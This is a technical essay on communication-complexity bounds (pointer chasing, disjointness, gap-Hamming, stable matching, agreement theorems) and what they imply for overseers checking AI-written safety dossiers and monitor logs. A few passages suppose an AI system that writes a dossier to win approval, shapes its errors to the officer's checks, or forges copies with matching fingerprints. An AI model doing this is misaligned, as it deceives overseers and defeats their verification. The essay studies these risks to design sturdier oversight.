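A k-hop question might be "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", where different agents hold the facts about George's friend and that friend's boss. The manager asks all the agents who George's friend is, receives a name, and then asks who that person's boss is. Adding agents doesn't shorten the chain. In the worst case, different agents hold consecutive facts, as in the example of the five balls with alternating instructions. The number of messages must then grow in proportion to k, and the depth can be lower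 than that by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Many rounds, few bits

The messages in k-hop reasoning are short. The paper's experiments used 50 names, 20 relations such as "boss" or "teacher", and up to 500 facts. A question that gives one name and one relation takes about 10 bits, and the name in the answer takes about 6, so a chain of 20 hops takes about 320 bits. If the agents had to report before anyone asked a question, as in the one-way index problem, they might have to send nearly all the facts, or about 8,000 bits.

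Duris, Galil and Schnitger (1983), in *Lower Bounds on Communication Complexity*, proved that allowing even one fewer message can greatly increase the number of bits two computers must exchange. In their problem, often called pointer chasing, each point in a network has one arrow to another point, and the computers must decide whether a path of k + 1 arrows leads from the first point to the last. They need on the order of k · log n bits with k messages, but at least on the order of √n / (k⁴ · log³ n) bits with k − 1 messages, however the input is split evenly between them. Intuitively, the deciding computer ends up "one vertex behind". The other computer lacks the path's current position, so it must send a long list of possible continuations.

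The formula describes growth for very large inputs, and even when n is a million and k is 2, it gives less than one bit. The 500-fact example is a better guide to practical sizes, and in it follow-up questions reduce communication about twenty-five-fold. The officer who traces a change in feedstock through temperature and pressure to a valve setting similarly needs only a few figures, but she must have each one before she can ask for the next.

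### Tests with Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They programmed the order of communication themselves and told each model its role. For comparison, they had eight copies of a model each read the whole input and vote. They left out models trained for long reasoning because they couldn't have checked whether models with hidden reasoning followed the prescribed method.

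For recall, a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco was hidden in a long text of essays. As the text grew, voting with the 8B model became less accurate, while the accuracy of a team that divided the text stayed about the same. On short lists of random keys and values, dividing the work brought no clear benefit, and voting with the 70B model sometimes did better. One possible reason is that an agent whose part doesn't contain the key may invent a value.

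The parity tests, in which merging did better than voting, used strings of 16 to 512 bits. More messages generally reduced the depth, as the theory predicts. With very many messages, depth rose slightly again because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure.

Parity is still fragile with merging. If each call errs independently with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2, where M is the number of calls. Merging 256 bits in groups of four takes 85 calls. With an error rate of 1 per cent per call, the final answer is wrong 41 per cent of the time. With a rate of 0.1 per cent, it is wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

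The k-hop tests used chains of 4 to 20 facts and gave each worker 20 facts. Asking one question at a time generally beat voting, by a wider margin on longer chains. The depth rose with the number of hops. Voting sometimes won on chains of four facts. The researchers suggest that with so few hops, the risk of a mistake in one of the rounds outweighed the difficulty of finding the facts in a longer text.

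## Do the bounds hold only for worst-case inputs?

For protocols that are allowed to err, a worst-case lower bound implies that short protocols fail often on an entire distribution of inputs. A licensing officer who judges a few hundred dossiers in her career may still never meet the inputs behind the bound. Whether the bound matters in practice therefore depends on whether real tasks have a distribution like that.

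### Yao's minimax principle

Suppose the inputs come from a known distribution μ, and the officer accepts an error rate of ε. The distributional complexity of f is the fewest bits a deterministic protocol needs to be right with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from μ. The designer can tailor the protocol to μ.

Bun (2019) gives an easy case in *Lecture Notes 4*. Alice and Bob each hold a random n-bit number and want to know whose is larger. Alice sends her leading bit, and Bob compares it with his own and announces the answer. Half the time the bits differ, and Bob knows the answer. Otherwise he guesses, and is right half the time. This two-bit protocol is right in 75 per cent of cases. If Alice sends ten leading bits, Bob errs about once in 2,000 cases. Both protocols would do no better than guessing if the numbers always agreed in their first thousand bits.

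Yao's minimax principle connects this average-case measure with randomized protocols:

R_ε(f) = the maximum, over all distributions μ, of the distributional complexity of f under μ with error ε.

Here R_ε(f) is the fewest bits with which a protocol with public randomness can keep its error to ε on every input.

The proof treats the problem as a game. A designer picks a protocol of at most c bits, an adversary picks a pair of inputs, and the designer wins if the protocol is right on that pair. Both may choose at random, so the designer's strategy is a randomized protocol and the adversary's is an input distribution. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that neither player in such a game loses anything by announcing a well-chosen random strategy in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces that she will pick each option a third of the time still breaks even on average. So if no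 randomized protocol of at most c bits reaches a success rate of 1 − ε on every input, there is a single input distribution on which every such protocol has a success rate below 1 − ε.

The principle also shows that the objection is right about equality. A randomized test for equality uses about 20 bits and errs with probability at most one in a million, so for every input distribution, some fixed protocol of about 20 bits has an error rate no higher than that. The bound of n + 1 bits applies only when no error is allowed.

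The error rate the officer accepts can matter as much as the distribution. Suppose 98 dossiers in 100 are clearly free of conflicts, and in the other two the answer is the inner product of two random million-bit strings. If she always answers "no conflict", she errs in about 1 per cent of cases and needs no reports. To halve that error rate, she must get three-quarters of the hard cases right, which takes almost 500,000 bits. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck (2015), in *Correlation in Hard Distributions in Communication Complexity*, use a mixture of this sort to show that a small reduction in the permitted error can raise the communication needed from zero to order n bits.

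### Inner product on random strings

The discrepancy proof for inner product uses the uniform distribution, in which every pair of strings is equally likely. Its lower bound of about n/2 bits is therefore an average-case bound and does not depend on contrived inputs.

The bound also applies to protocols that barely beat guessing. Bun points out in *Lecture Notes 5* (2019) that the communication required remains proportional to n even when a protocol's advantage is exponentially small. With strings of a million bits, a protocol that is right with probability ½ + 2^(−250,000) still needs at least 250,001 bits of communication.

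Like inner product, most functions need communication proportional to n "in a very strong probabilistic sense", as Chor and Goldreich (1984) showed in *Unbiased Bits From Sources of Weak Randomness and Probabilistic Communication Complexity*. But most functions are arbitrary tables of answers that nobody would ask about, so this result gives little reason to expect the same of a question about relief valves.

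Real chapters are also far from random strings. Chor and Goldreich therefore studied inputs from any distribution in which no single string is too probable, and Lindsey's lemma shows what happens to inner product in that setting. Suppose Alice's string is equally likely to be any of 2^a strings, Bob's is equally likely to be any of 2^b, and the two are independent. The discrepancy is then at most 2^((n − a − b)/2), which gives

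c ≥ (a + b − n)/2 − log₂(1/(2ε)),

where ½ + ε is the protocol's chance of being right. If a and b are both three-quarters of n, the protocol still needs about n/4 bits. If each chapter would compress to a quarter of its length, a + b is only n/2, and the formula gives no bound at all.

Redundancy alone doesn't make the task easy. If both strings are random in the same quarter of the positions and zero everywhere else, Alice and Bob still have to compute an inner product of length n/4. If they are random in different quarters, the answer is always even and Alice and Bob need not communicate. The strings are equally redundant in both cases, so the officer can't tell which case she is in just from knowing that the text is redundant.

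### Disjointness with independent lists

Disjointness gives the objection much more support. In *Complexity classes in communication complexity theory*, Babai, Frankl and Simon (1986) proved an upper bound of about √n · log n bits for independently drawn sets and a lower bound of order √n. Bottesch and colleagues removed the log n factor from the upper bound, so the hardest independently drawn inputs need on the order of √n bits.

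Their protocol repeatedly discards elements that cannot matter. Suppose Bob's set contains more than √n of the elements still in play.

1. Bob sends one bit to let Alice know that his set is large.
2. Alice works out the chance that a large set from Bob's distribution would miss hers completely. If the chance is tiny, she announces that the sets overlap, and she is rarely wrong.
3. Otherwise, they use public randomness to draw a series of sets that Bob might have held. Alice names the first one that has nothing in common with hers. Such sets are fairly frequent, so its position in the series is a small number and takes few bits.
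4. Both strike out every element of that set. Alice has none of them, so no common element can be lost.

If Alice's set is the large one, they swap roles. Each round removes at least √n elements, so there are at most √n rounds. Once both sets are small, they finish with an older protocol for small sets, which uses on the order of √n more bits.

*Communication Complexity of Disjointness Under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof that explains the saving in terms of rectangles. If two independently drawn sets have a reasonable chance of being disjoint, there is a family of sets for Alice and a family for Bob such that every pairing is disjoint and each family has probability at least about 2^(−√n), up to a constant in the exponent. On Razborov's distribution, by contrast, such rectangles are exponentially small in n.

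The saving depends on back-and-forth communication. Bottesch and colleagues note that with a single message, independent inputs still require on the order of n bits. The index problem is a special case, in which Alice's set is a random half of the elements and Bob's is a single random element. Two messages are enough to reduce the communication to about √n · log n bits.

### Disjointness with related lists

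Two documents about the same plant are not independent. Mutual information measures how far they are from it, as the number of bits that one input reveals about the other on average. It is zero for independent inputs and can be as high as n for two n-bit strings. Bottesch and colleagues proved that when the mutual information is at most k bits, the cost of disjointness for the hardest such distribution is of order

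√(n(k + 1)).

The formula comes from the same protocol. When the sets are related, Alice has to draw Bob's possible sets based on her own, which Bob can't see, so describing each one takes about k + 1 bits. If the rounds continue until both sets have at most S elements, there are at most n/S rounds, which take about n(k + 1)/S bits in total. The last stage takes about S bits. These two amounts are equal when S = √(n(k + 1)).

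For a directory of a million people, and leaving constants aside, the formula gives:

| Mutual information k, in bits | Cost √(n(k + 1)), in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the relationship between the lists is 1 per cent of its maximum, the communication required can therefore reach 10 per cent of its maximum, a hundred times the amount required for independent lists.

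The formula describes the hardest distribution with a given k, and others with the same k can be easier. For example, two copies of the same list have a lot of mutual information, but they overlap unless the list is empty. In the hard distributions, the two lists overlap far less than independent lists would. For k = 10,000, each list has about 69,000 names. Independent lists of that length would share about 4,800 names, but in the hard distribution they share exactly one name a quarter of the time and otherwise none.

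Some related documents do look like this. Suppose an agency keeps a list of possible reviewers and a list of shareholders. If it recruited the reviewers without looking at the shareholders, the lists may be close to independent, and a short exchange will usually settle whether they overlap. If a clerk has already removed the shareholders from the reviewer list but may have missed one, the lists share at most one name. Chapters of a dossier may be similar, since engineers reconcile them before filing and only the conflicts they missed remain. Reconciling the chapters makes the dossier safer, but it can also make the last conflict harder to find from short reports.

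A list of thirty reviewers takes only about 600 bits to send in full, however it relates to the shareholder list. The officer's problem would require a lot of communication only if both lists were long.

Rare cases can increase the communication required even when the inputs are nearly independent. Bottesch and colleagues mix a small share of strongly related pairs of lists with independent ones, keeping the mutual information of the mixture to at most one bit. At error rate ε, the two parties must then exchange at least on the order of √(n/ε) bits. For a million names and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is about 100,000 bits. For fully independent lists, the upper bound from Hunter and colleagues is only about 3,600 bits at the same error rate. Both figures omit constant factors. An average measure of how related two documents are can therefore miss the few cases that matter to an overseer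 who needs a very low error rate.

Correlation affects other functions differently. Suppose Alice holds a point and Bob a line in a finite geometry with about 2^n points, and they want to know whether the point lies on the line. If their inputs are independent, a fixed number of bits is enough for any n, but in the worst case the number of bits needed grows in proportion to n. Bottesch and colleagues also prove that certain functions need only order log n bits until the mutual information between the inputs reaches a fixed fraction of n, even though they can need order n bits in the worst case. For inner product, independent inputs are already as hard as correlated ones.

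### Stable matching in the worst case

Researchers have studied one practical task, stable matching, from both sides. Suppose there are n applicants and n employers with one job each. Every applicant ranks the employers, and every employer ranks the applicants. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning an applicant and an employer who both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Admission systems for schools and hospital training posts use stable matching procedures.

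In *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues, 2014), Alice knows all the applicants' rankings and Bob knows all the employers'. The paper proves that they must exchange at least on the order of n² bits to find a stable matching, even with randomized protocols. The same bound applies to checking whether a proposed matching is stable.

Disjointness reduces to checking whether a proposed matching is stable. The elements are the n(n − 1) pairs (i, j) of an applicant i and an employer j other than i's proposed partner. Alice writes the applicants' rankings, placing employer j above applicant i's proposed partner if (i, j) is in her set and below otherwise. Bob writes the employers' rankings from his set in the same way. A pair is blocking exactly when it belongs to both sets, so the matching is stable exactly when the sets are disjoint. Any protocol that checks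 stability therefore also solves disjointness on about n² elements, which requires on the order of n² bits of communication. For 10,000 applicants, that is on the order of 100 million bits.

A conflict between two chapters, such as the one over the relief valve, has the same form as a blocking pair.

Gonczarowski and colleagues show that even finding a matching that shares well over half of its pairs with some stable matching still takes order n² bits. Estimating what share of all possible pairs are blocking takes only about log n bits, because Alice and Bob can test a few pairs at random. But a matching with few blocking pairs can still differ greatly from every stable matching. In one of their examples, a matching has a single blocking pair but shares no pairs with the only stable matching.

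### Stable matching in typical markets

In the standard method, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962, applicants apply to employers in order of preference. Each employer keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. In the worst case, this takes on the order of n² applications. If all rankings are random and independent, it takes about n · log n on average, or roughly nine or ten applications per applicant when there are 10,000 applicants.

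Completely random rankings are unrealistic, since most employers value experience and good grades. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Clearing Matching Markets Efficiently*, allow for this. In their model, an employer's value for an applicant is the sum of a systematic score, for things such as education, and an idiosyncratic score, for personal fit. The applicants' own preferences can be anything. The model makes several assumptions:

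- The applicant and the employer both know the systematic score, without having to communicate it.
- The idiosyncratic scores at each employer are independent draws from one distribution.
- That distribution has a heavy tail, so exceptionally good fits are not too rare.
- The range of systematic scores grows no faster than a power of log n, so that personal fit always has a real influence.

Under these conditions, finding a stable matching takes about √n bits per participant, up to logarithmic factors, where n now counts both sides of the market. In the worst case, it takes on the order of n bits per participant. With a million participants, that means about 1,000 bits each instead of about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

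The protocol prevents applications that, with high probability, would all have been rejected. Each employer first groups applicants by systematic score and signals its favourites within each group. Applicants then apply in order of preference, but only to employers that have signalled them or whose published minimum score they meet. An employer raises its minimum once enough people who meet it have applied, because by then it has almost certainly found somebody very good.

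These savings appear only in large markets. Under the proof's rule, an employer raises its minimum after about 8 · √n · ln n applications. In a market of 5,000 applicants and 5,000 employers, that is about 7,500, more than the number of applicants, so no employer would ever raise its minimum. A practical version would need smaller constants.

Ashlagi and colleagues also show that heavy communication can again be necessary if personal fit has no effect or if systematic scores can differ without limit, because their model can then reproduce any set of rankings, including the hard ones. They call the correlations in the worst-case preferences "contrived", but those preferences are also drawn from a distribution, as the minimax principle requires, and the problem remains hard even when every participant knows that distribution. In general, no protocol can do much better than √n bits. If everyone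 finds about √n random partners acceptable, each participant has on average only one mutually acceptable partner, and finding that partner takes on the order of √n bits.

The protocol may also need many rounds of messages. Ashlagi and colleagues construct a market that meets all their assumptions but needs on the order of n bits per participant if only two rounds are possible. Two rounds and about (log n)⁴ bits are enough under the stricter assumption that participants fall into publicly known tiers and have random preferences within each tier.

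Later work also looks for the features of a market that determine how much communication it needs. *Utility-Based Communication Requirements for Stable Matching in Large Markets* (2022) starts from the observation that standard communication bounds cannot explain why two markets of the same size might need different amounts. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025) finds that signals from the larger side of an unbalanced market can fail when the scores known before interviews outweigh what the interviews reveal. This condition is similar to the one Ashlagi and colleagues place on personal fit.

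### From matching to dossiers

Checking a matching resembles the officer's task more closely than finding one does. In the market with random rankings, an applicant typically prefers only about nine employers to the one she gets from the Gale–Shapley method. She can name them in about 120 bits, and each of those employers can then check whether it prefers her to the applicant it got. For 10,000 applicants, this takes about 1.2 million bits, compared with 100 million in the worst case. Because the applicants' lists are so short, the check needs little communication even though the matching process has removed every blocking pair, which is the kind of avoidance that makes disjointness hard.

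A dossier could work in the same way if each chapter had only a few features that might conflict with other chapters, and that chapter's reviewer could recognise them. The matching results show that a task with a quadratic worst case can have this property and that researchers can identify the assumptions responsible, but they don't show that safety dossiers have it.

Of those assumptions, independence is the hardest to carry over. Personal fit at one employer is independent of fit at another, but one late design change can introduce errors into six chapters of a dossier at once. The market's participants also have little reason to disrupt the process, since Ashlagi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no applicant gains by departing from the protocol while the others follow it. An AI system that wrote a dossier to win approval might have a reason to disrupt the review, and the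 distribution of its errors could then depend on how the officer checks.

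## Do random protocols and approximate answers make the tasks cheap?

With randomness, equality takes little communication, but disjointness and inner product still take a lot, and the protocol for equality shows why. Accepting an approximate answer helps with different tasks, mainly those whose answer is an average or a count.

### Fingerprints for equality

Suppose two offices each hold a copy of a dossier a million bits long and want to know whether the copies match. Roughgarden describes the standard protocol, which uses public randomness:

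1. Alice and Bob read a random string r, as long as the dossier, from the public random bits.
2. Alice computes the inner product of her copy with r and sends the result, which is one bit.
3. Bob computes the inner product of his copy with r and compares the two bits.
4. They repeat this with fresh random strings until Alice has sent k bits. Bob answers "equal" if every bit matched and "not equal" otherwise.

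Identical copies always pass. If the copies differ, each random string exposes the difference with probability exactly one-half. For example, 1011 and 1010 differ only in the last position. If r is 0110, both inner products are odd. If r is 0111, the first is even and the second is odd. The results differ whenever the last bit of r is 1 and match whenever it is 0, regardless of the other bits. Alice's k bits therefore act as a fingerprint of her copy that misses a difference with probability 2^(−k), or about one in a million for 20 bits.

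This guarantee covers every pair of files, but only if the random strings are independent of the files. An AI system that prepared both copies and knew the strings in advance could easily write two different copies with the same fingerprint. The officer should therefore draw the strings after both offices have filed their copies.

### Newman's theorem

Newman's theorem, from 1991, shows that about log n extra bits of communication are enough to replace public random bits. Sending Bob the random strings themselves would take k times as many bits as sending the dossier.

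Before they see their inputs, the parties agree on a list of t outcomes of the public coin tosses. If the list is drawn at random, then for any one pair of inputs, the share of entries that lead to a wrong answer is close to the protocol's error rate, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as t grows. There are 4ⁿ pairs of inputs, so some list with length proportional to n works for every pair. Alice picks an entry at random and sends Bob its number, which takes about log₂ n bits plus a constant, and both use that entry as their random bits.

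The list works for every pair of inputs, so it can be public. Even an author who has studied it cannot defeat the test, as long as Alice picks the entry after the copies are fixed.

Mande and de Wolf (2021), in *Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality*, sharpened the theorem and showed that equality with private randomness and error ε takes at most log₂(n/ε²) + 4 bits. For the million-bit dossier and an error of one in 1,000, this bound is about 44 bits, compared with 10 when the randomness is public.

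Alice's choice of entry helps only if Bob knows it, and in many factored schemes the workers report only to the judge. *Quantum Communication Cannot Simulate a Public Coin* notes that in this setting equality takes about √n bits with private coins, or roughly 1,000 for the dossier, but only a constant number with public coins. The officer can avoid the extra communication by sending both offices the same randomly chosen entry number before they write.

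### Why fingerprints fail for disjointness and inner product

The equality problem is to decide whether the string of differences between x and y is all zeros. The parity of that string over any set of positions is Alice's parity plus Bob's parity, so each party can compute its share alone. This is why the fingerprint, like plain parity, needs little communication.

Two sets are disjoint if the string marking the positions where x and y both have a one is all zeros. If the sets share an element, a random parity of this string would also reveal it half the time. But each term depends on both inputs, so this parity is an inner product over about half the positions, and computing it takes on the order of n bits. Other randomized protocols can't avoid linear communication either, because the linear lower bounds for disjointness and inner product already allow randomness.

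Randomized protocols can solve some problems related to equality with little communication. Determining which of two n-bit numbers is larger takes on the order of log n bits. Deciding whether two strings differ in at most k positions takes on the order of k · log k bits, whatever their length, according to *No Complete Problem for Constant-Cost Randomized Communication* (2024). For k = 10, that is a few dozen bits, ignoring constants.

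Researchers know few other problems where the communication needed doesn't grow with the input. *Constant-Cost Communication is not Reducible to k-Hamming Distance* (2024) describes the k-differences problems as essentially the only examples known until then. *Equality is Far Weaker than Constant-Cost Communication* (Göös, Harms and Riazanov, 2025) studies a different one. Alice and Bob each hold a large table of bits and want to know whether the entries where the tables differ form a block, meaning every combination of certain rows with certain columns. An officer might use this to check whether two versions of a spreadsheet differ only by one uniform edit.

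Each run of the protocol uses public randomness to pick two sets of rows and two sets of columns, and Alice sends the parity of her entries in each of the four row-column combinations. Bob adds his own parities and checks whether the four results could come from a block. A true block always passes, and anything else fails with probability at least 9/64. After 46 runs, or 184 bits from Alice, the chance of missing a violation is below one in 1,000, however large the tables are.

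### The cost of sampling

Suppose an AI monitor and a human panel have each marked the same million disputed conversations as acceptable or unacceptable. Alice's office holds the monitor's marks, Bob's holds the panel's, and the officer wants to know how often the two sets of marks agree. Alice and Bob use public randomness to pick m conversations, Alice sends her marks for those, and Bob calculates the share that match his.

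The standard error of this estimate is at most 1/(2√m), so if m = 1/ε², the estimate is within ε of the truth about 95 per cent of the time. Getting within 5 percentage points takes 400 bits, and getting within 1 point takes 10,000. Those figures would be the same for a billion conversations. But getting within 0.1 points takes a million bits, which is everything Alice has. She can halve this by never sending the same mark twice, but she would still be sending half her input.

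A cleverer protocol can do only slightly better than sampling. Hadar, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Communication Complexity of Estimating Correlations*, considered very long random strings with an unknown correlation and found exactly how many bits are needed to estimate it. For the same worst-case average error, the best possible protocol uses about 28 per cent fewer bits than sampling, so 10,000 bits would become about 7,200. Even this saving is impractical, because the number of positions Alice must examine grows exponentially with the number of bits she sends.

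### The gap-Hamming bound

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. In the gap-Hamming problem, Alice and Bob each hold an n-bit string. They know that the distance between the strings is either at most n/2 − g or at least n/2 + g, and they must decide which. Any protocol that estimates the distance to within less than g also solves this problem, so a lower bound on communication for gap-Hamming also applies to estimating the distance that accurately.

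Chakrabarti and Regev (2010), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance*, proved that the cost is of order

min(n, n²/g²),

even with randomness and unlimited conversation. Since g is a fraction ε = g/n of the length, this is the smaller of n and 1/ε², which matches sampling up to a constant factor. With a gap of √n, which is 0.1 per cent of a million, the parties can do little better than send everything. As with inner product, the bound of order n holds even if both strings are uniformly random and independent.

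Hadar and colleagues give an intuitive reason. If two strings have correlation ρ, each bit the parties exchange provides at most ρ² bits of evidence that the correlation isn't zero. With a million positions and a gap of √n, ρ is about 0.002, so the parties must exchange at least about 250,000 bits to get one bit of evidence.

Chakrabarti and Regev's own proof uses rectangles, but it has to overcome a difficulty that did not arise for disjointness. Some large rectangles consist almost entirely of pairs with the same answer. One such rectangle contains every pair in which Alice's million-bit string starts with 100,000 zeros and Bob's with 100,000 ones, and these strings typically differ in about 550,000 positions. Because of such rectangles, the standard argument gives a bound no better than about √n.

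To get round this, Chakrabarti and Regev add "joker" pairs, for which the protocol may give either answer. Suppose a large rectangle contains far more pairs with one answer than with the other. Its share of all the jokers is then about 3/2 times its share of all the pairs with the more common answer. A protocol's rectangles don't overlap, so their shares of the jokers add up to at most one. Large rectangles dominated by one answer can therefore cover only about two-thirds of the pairs with that answer, and a short protocol will be wrong on many of the rest.

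### Approximate counts of hard judgements

In gap-Hamming, each comparison is trivial and only the total is hard. Sawettamalya and Yu proved a more general result, a gap-majority lemma, for totals of harder questions. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and the parties must reveal I bits of information to answer it correctly 50.1 per cent of the time. Given n independent copies of the question, they must reveal about nI bits, less a constant number of bits per copy, to tell with 99 per cent reliability which answer is more common when its lead is at least 0.01√n.

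The proof considers an outsider who reads the whole conversation but sees neither input. For this outsider, the variance of the lead starts at n, and Sawettamalya and Yu show that a successful protocol must reduce it to 0.99n or less. They then split the protocol into two, each for half the copies, which divides the information and the remaining variance between them with small losses. Repeated halving leaves a protocol for one copy that reveals about 1/n of the original information, plus a constant, and still answers better than chance.

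This also gives a short new proof of the gap-Hamming bound. Each copy is a small disjointness problem on k elements, and Alice and Bob each encode their set as a block of 4k² positions. The two blocks agree in 2k more positions than they disagree if the sets share an element, and disagree in 2k more positions than they agree if the sets are disjoint. An accurate estimate of the total Hamming distance would therefore be enough to determine whether most of the pairs overlap, which by the lemma requires a lot of communication.

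When an overseer estimates by sampling, the total communication is the number of samples multiplied by the bits each judgement takes. Suppose that deciding whether two chapters conflict takes 1,000 bits, and the overseer wants to know what share of 10,000 pairs conflict. Sampling 400 pairs takes 400,000 bits and gives an answer to within 5 percentage points. Reducing the error to about 1 point can take on the order of 10 million bits, as many as checking every pair.

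### Which judgements tolerate error?

Randomness and approximation help most with averages and counts. The officer who wants to know how often the monitor and the panel agree can usually accept an error of one or two percentage points. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) discusses, similarly estimates how common certain behaviours are when a model receives prompts like those in real use. If a single worker can judge each item, the workers can send exact totals, and sampling mainly reduces how much they read.

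Parity has no useful approximate answer, since an estimate that may be off by one leaves both odd and even possible. Suppose a safety interlock switches between on and off whenever two operators turn their keys in the same minute, and each operator keeps a separate log. Working out whether the interlock is on after two years means computing the inner product of the logs modulo 2 over about a million minutes, and knowing the number of shared minutes to within 0.1 per cent does not help. In practice, the operators would turn their keys rarely enough to list the times, and a well-run plant would record the interlock's state directly.

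A yes-or-no rule can require a little communication or a lot, depending on how close the true value is to the threshold. Suppose the officer will keep the AI monitor only if it agrees with the panel on more than half of the million disputed conversations. The table shows roughly how many marks Alice must send for an error rate of about 2 per cent.

| True rate of agreement | Marks needed |
|---|---|
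| 60% | 100 |
| 55% | 400 |
| 51% | 10,000 |
| 50.1% | 500,000 |

The gap-Hamming bound shows that no other protocol avoids this growth. The officer doesn't know the true rate in advance, so she can't tell which row applies.

The same arithmetic applies to election audits, although the main work there is reading ballots. In *ClipAudit*, Rivest (2017) proposes drawing ballots at random until the reported winner's lead in the sample, a − b, reaches β√(a + b), or until no ballots are left. The constant β depends on the number of ballots cast and the risk the auditors accept. If the winner leads by a fraction d of the votes, the audit requires about β²/d² ballots, so a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. According to *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019), when nearly everyone votes for the same candidate, fewer than 20 ballots can identify the winner with a 0.1 per cent risk of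 error.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) includes a proposal to count every contest fully by hand if its margin is small enough. An overseer could similarly start with a small sample and make a full comparison only when the result is close to the threshold.

Sampling works worst when a single record decides the answer. Suppose that in one of a million logged conversations, a model helped somebody build a weapon. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 1 per cent chance of including that one, and raising the chance to 95 per cent requires sampling 950,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* notes that OpenAI's simulation also loses resolution when behaviours become rare enough.

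Researchers have found ways to estimate such risks without enormous samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer and extrapolates to the worst queries expected in a much larger deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the original produces rare harmful outputs. This requires access to the model's weights. Both methods estimate probabilities, so neither would find the one bad conversation in an existing log.

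Finding the harmful conversation may still take little communication if the workers read everything. A worker who can recognise it as harmful needs only one line to report it. If instead two copies of the log differ in one place, Alice and Bob can compare fingerprints of the first halves, continue with whichever half contains the difference, and locate it in 20 steps. With 15-bit fingerprints, this takes about 320 bits including Bob's replies and fails less than once in 1,000 runs.

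A task can still require a lot of communication when a record matters only because of something in another worker's files. For example, a login may be harmless unless an alarm was disabled in the same minute, and different workers may hold the two logs. Looking for such a minute is the disjointness problem, which requires a lot of communication even with random protocols. Estimating the overlap doesn't help either, because two lists of 500,000 minutes contain 1,000,000 different minutes if they are disjoint and 999,999 if they share one, and an estimate of that total with a 0.1 per cent error can be off by 1,000.

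## Do shared priors and shared context make the tasks cheap?

People who start from the same prior and take turns stating their estimates soon agree, however much evidence each of them holds. But the estimate they settle on can leave out most of that evidence, so this quick agreement may not be a way around the lower bounds.

### How fast a common prior brings agreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two honest, rational people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose Alice and Bob start from the same probabilities, see different evidence, and each estimate the chance that a plant is safe. If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, the estimates must be equal. Neither has to know what the other saw, because each person's estimate is evidence about what that person saw.

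Alice and Bob can reach this point by announcing their estimates in turn and updating each time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such a conversation ends in agreement if the world has finitely many possible states. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), the number of rounds in their result depends on the number of states, which can be astronomical for a long dossier. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, removed this dependence. He proved that two parties with a common prior agree within ε, except with probability δ, after at most

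1/(δε²) messages.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, whether the evidence fills a page or a library.

The proof uses the mean square of each party's estimate over the prior. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob forms a new one that takes hers into account. The mean square of his estimate exceeds hers by the mean squared difference between the two. If they still differ by more than ε with probability δ or more, the increase is more than δε². The same holds when Bob announces his. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

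An exact estimate may have infinitely many digits, so Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. Alice and Bob imagine an observer who shares their prior and hears every message but sees no evidence. They take turns reporting whether their own estimate is well above the observer's, well below it or close to it. The number of messages grows at the same rate as with exact estimates, but the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. With ε and δ at 0.1, the bound is about three million messages, which is more than Alice would need to send a million-bit chapter in full. The theorem guarantees fewer messages than sending everything only when the evidence is much larger than that.

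The failure probability δ is an average over the parties' shared prior. If that prior is wrong, states that both parties consider extremely rare may be common in reality, and the theorem does not guarantee agreement in those states. Aaronson conjectures that agreeing in every possible state can take on the order of n bits.

Exact common knowledge is less important. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends Aumann's theorem to parties with only approximate common knowledge and bounds how far apart their estimates can be.

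### Agreeing without finding the answer

In Chu and Shen's connector example, both agents say 50 per cent whatever they have seen, so they agree at once and exchanging more estimates will not change their minds. The same happens if Alice and Bob each hold one fair random bit and want the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Yet they could find the answer by telling each other their bits, which takes only two bits of communication.

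Inner product works the same way, which is why Aaronson's theorem doesn't contradict the lower bound. Suppose Alice and Bob hold random strings. If Alice's contains at least one 1, she gives "odd" a probability of exactly one half, and Bob does the same if his contains a 1. They then agree without exchanging any messages, but computing the answer still takes about n/2 bits. The lower bounds are about accuracy, which Aaronson deliberately left out of his definition of success.

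The licensing officer could run into this with the relief valve. Suppose 2 per cent of dossiers contain a valve that opens above its vessel's burst pressure, and neither pressure looks unusual by itself. The reviewers of chapters 4 and 21 would each put the chance of a conflict at about 2 per cent. She would learn from their agreement only how common such conflicts are across dossiers.

### When agreement pools the evidence

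The bits in the exclusive-or example are complements. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define the term through the value of evidence for a particular decision. Let V(A) be the expected payoff of the best decision somebody can make after seeing evidence A, and V(∅) the payoff with no evidence. Two pieces of evidence A and B are substitutes, in the weakest of their senses, if

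V(A and B) − V(A) ≤ V(B) − V(∅),

so that B is worth no more to somebody who has A than to somebody who has nothing. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way. For a commuter who must decide whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are typically substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

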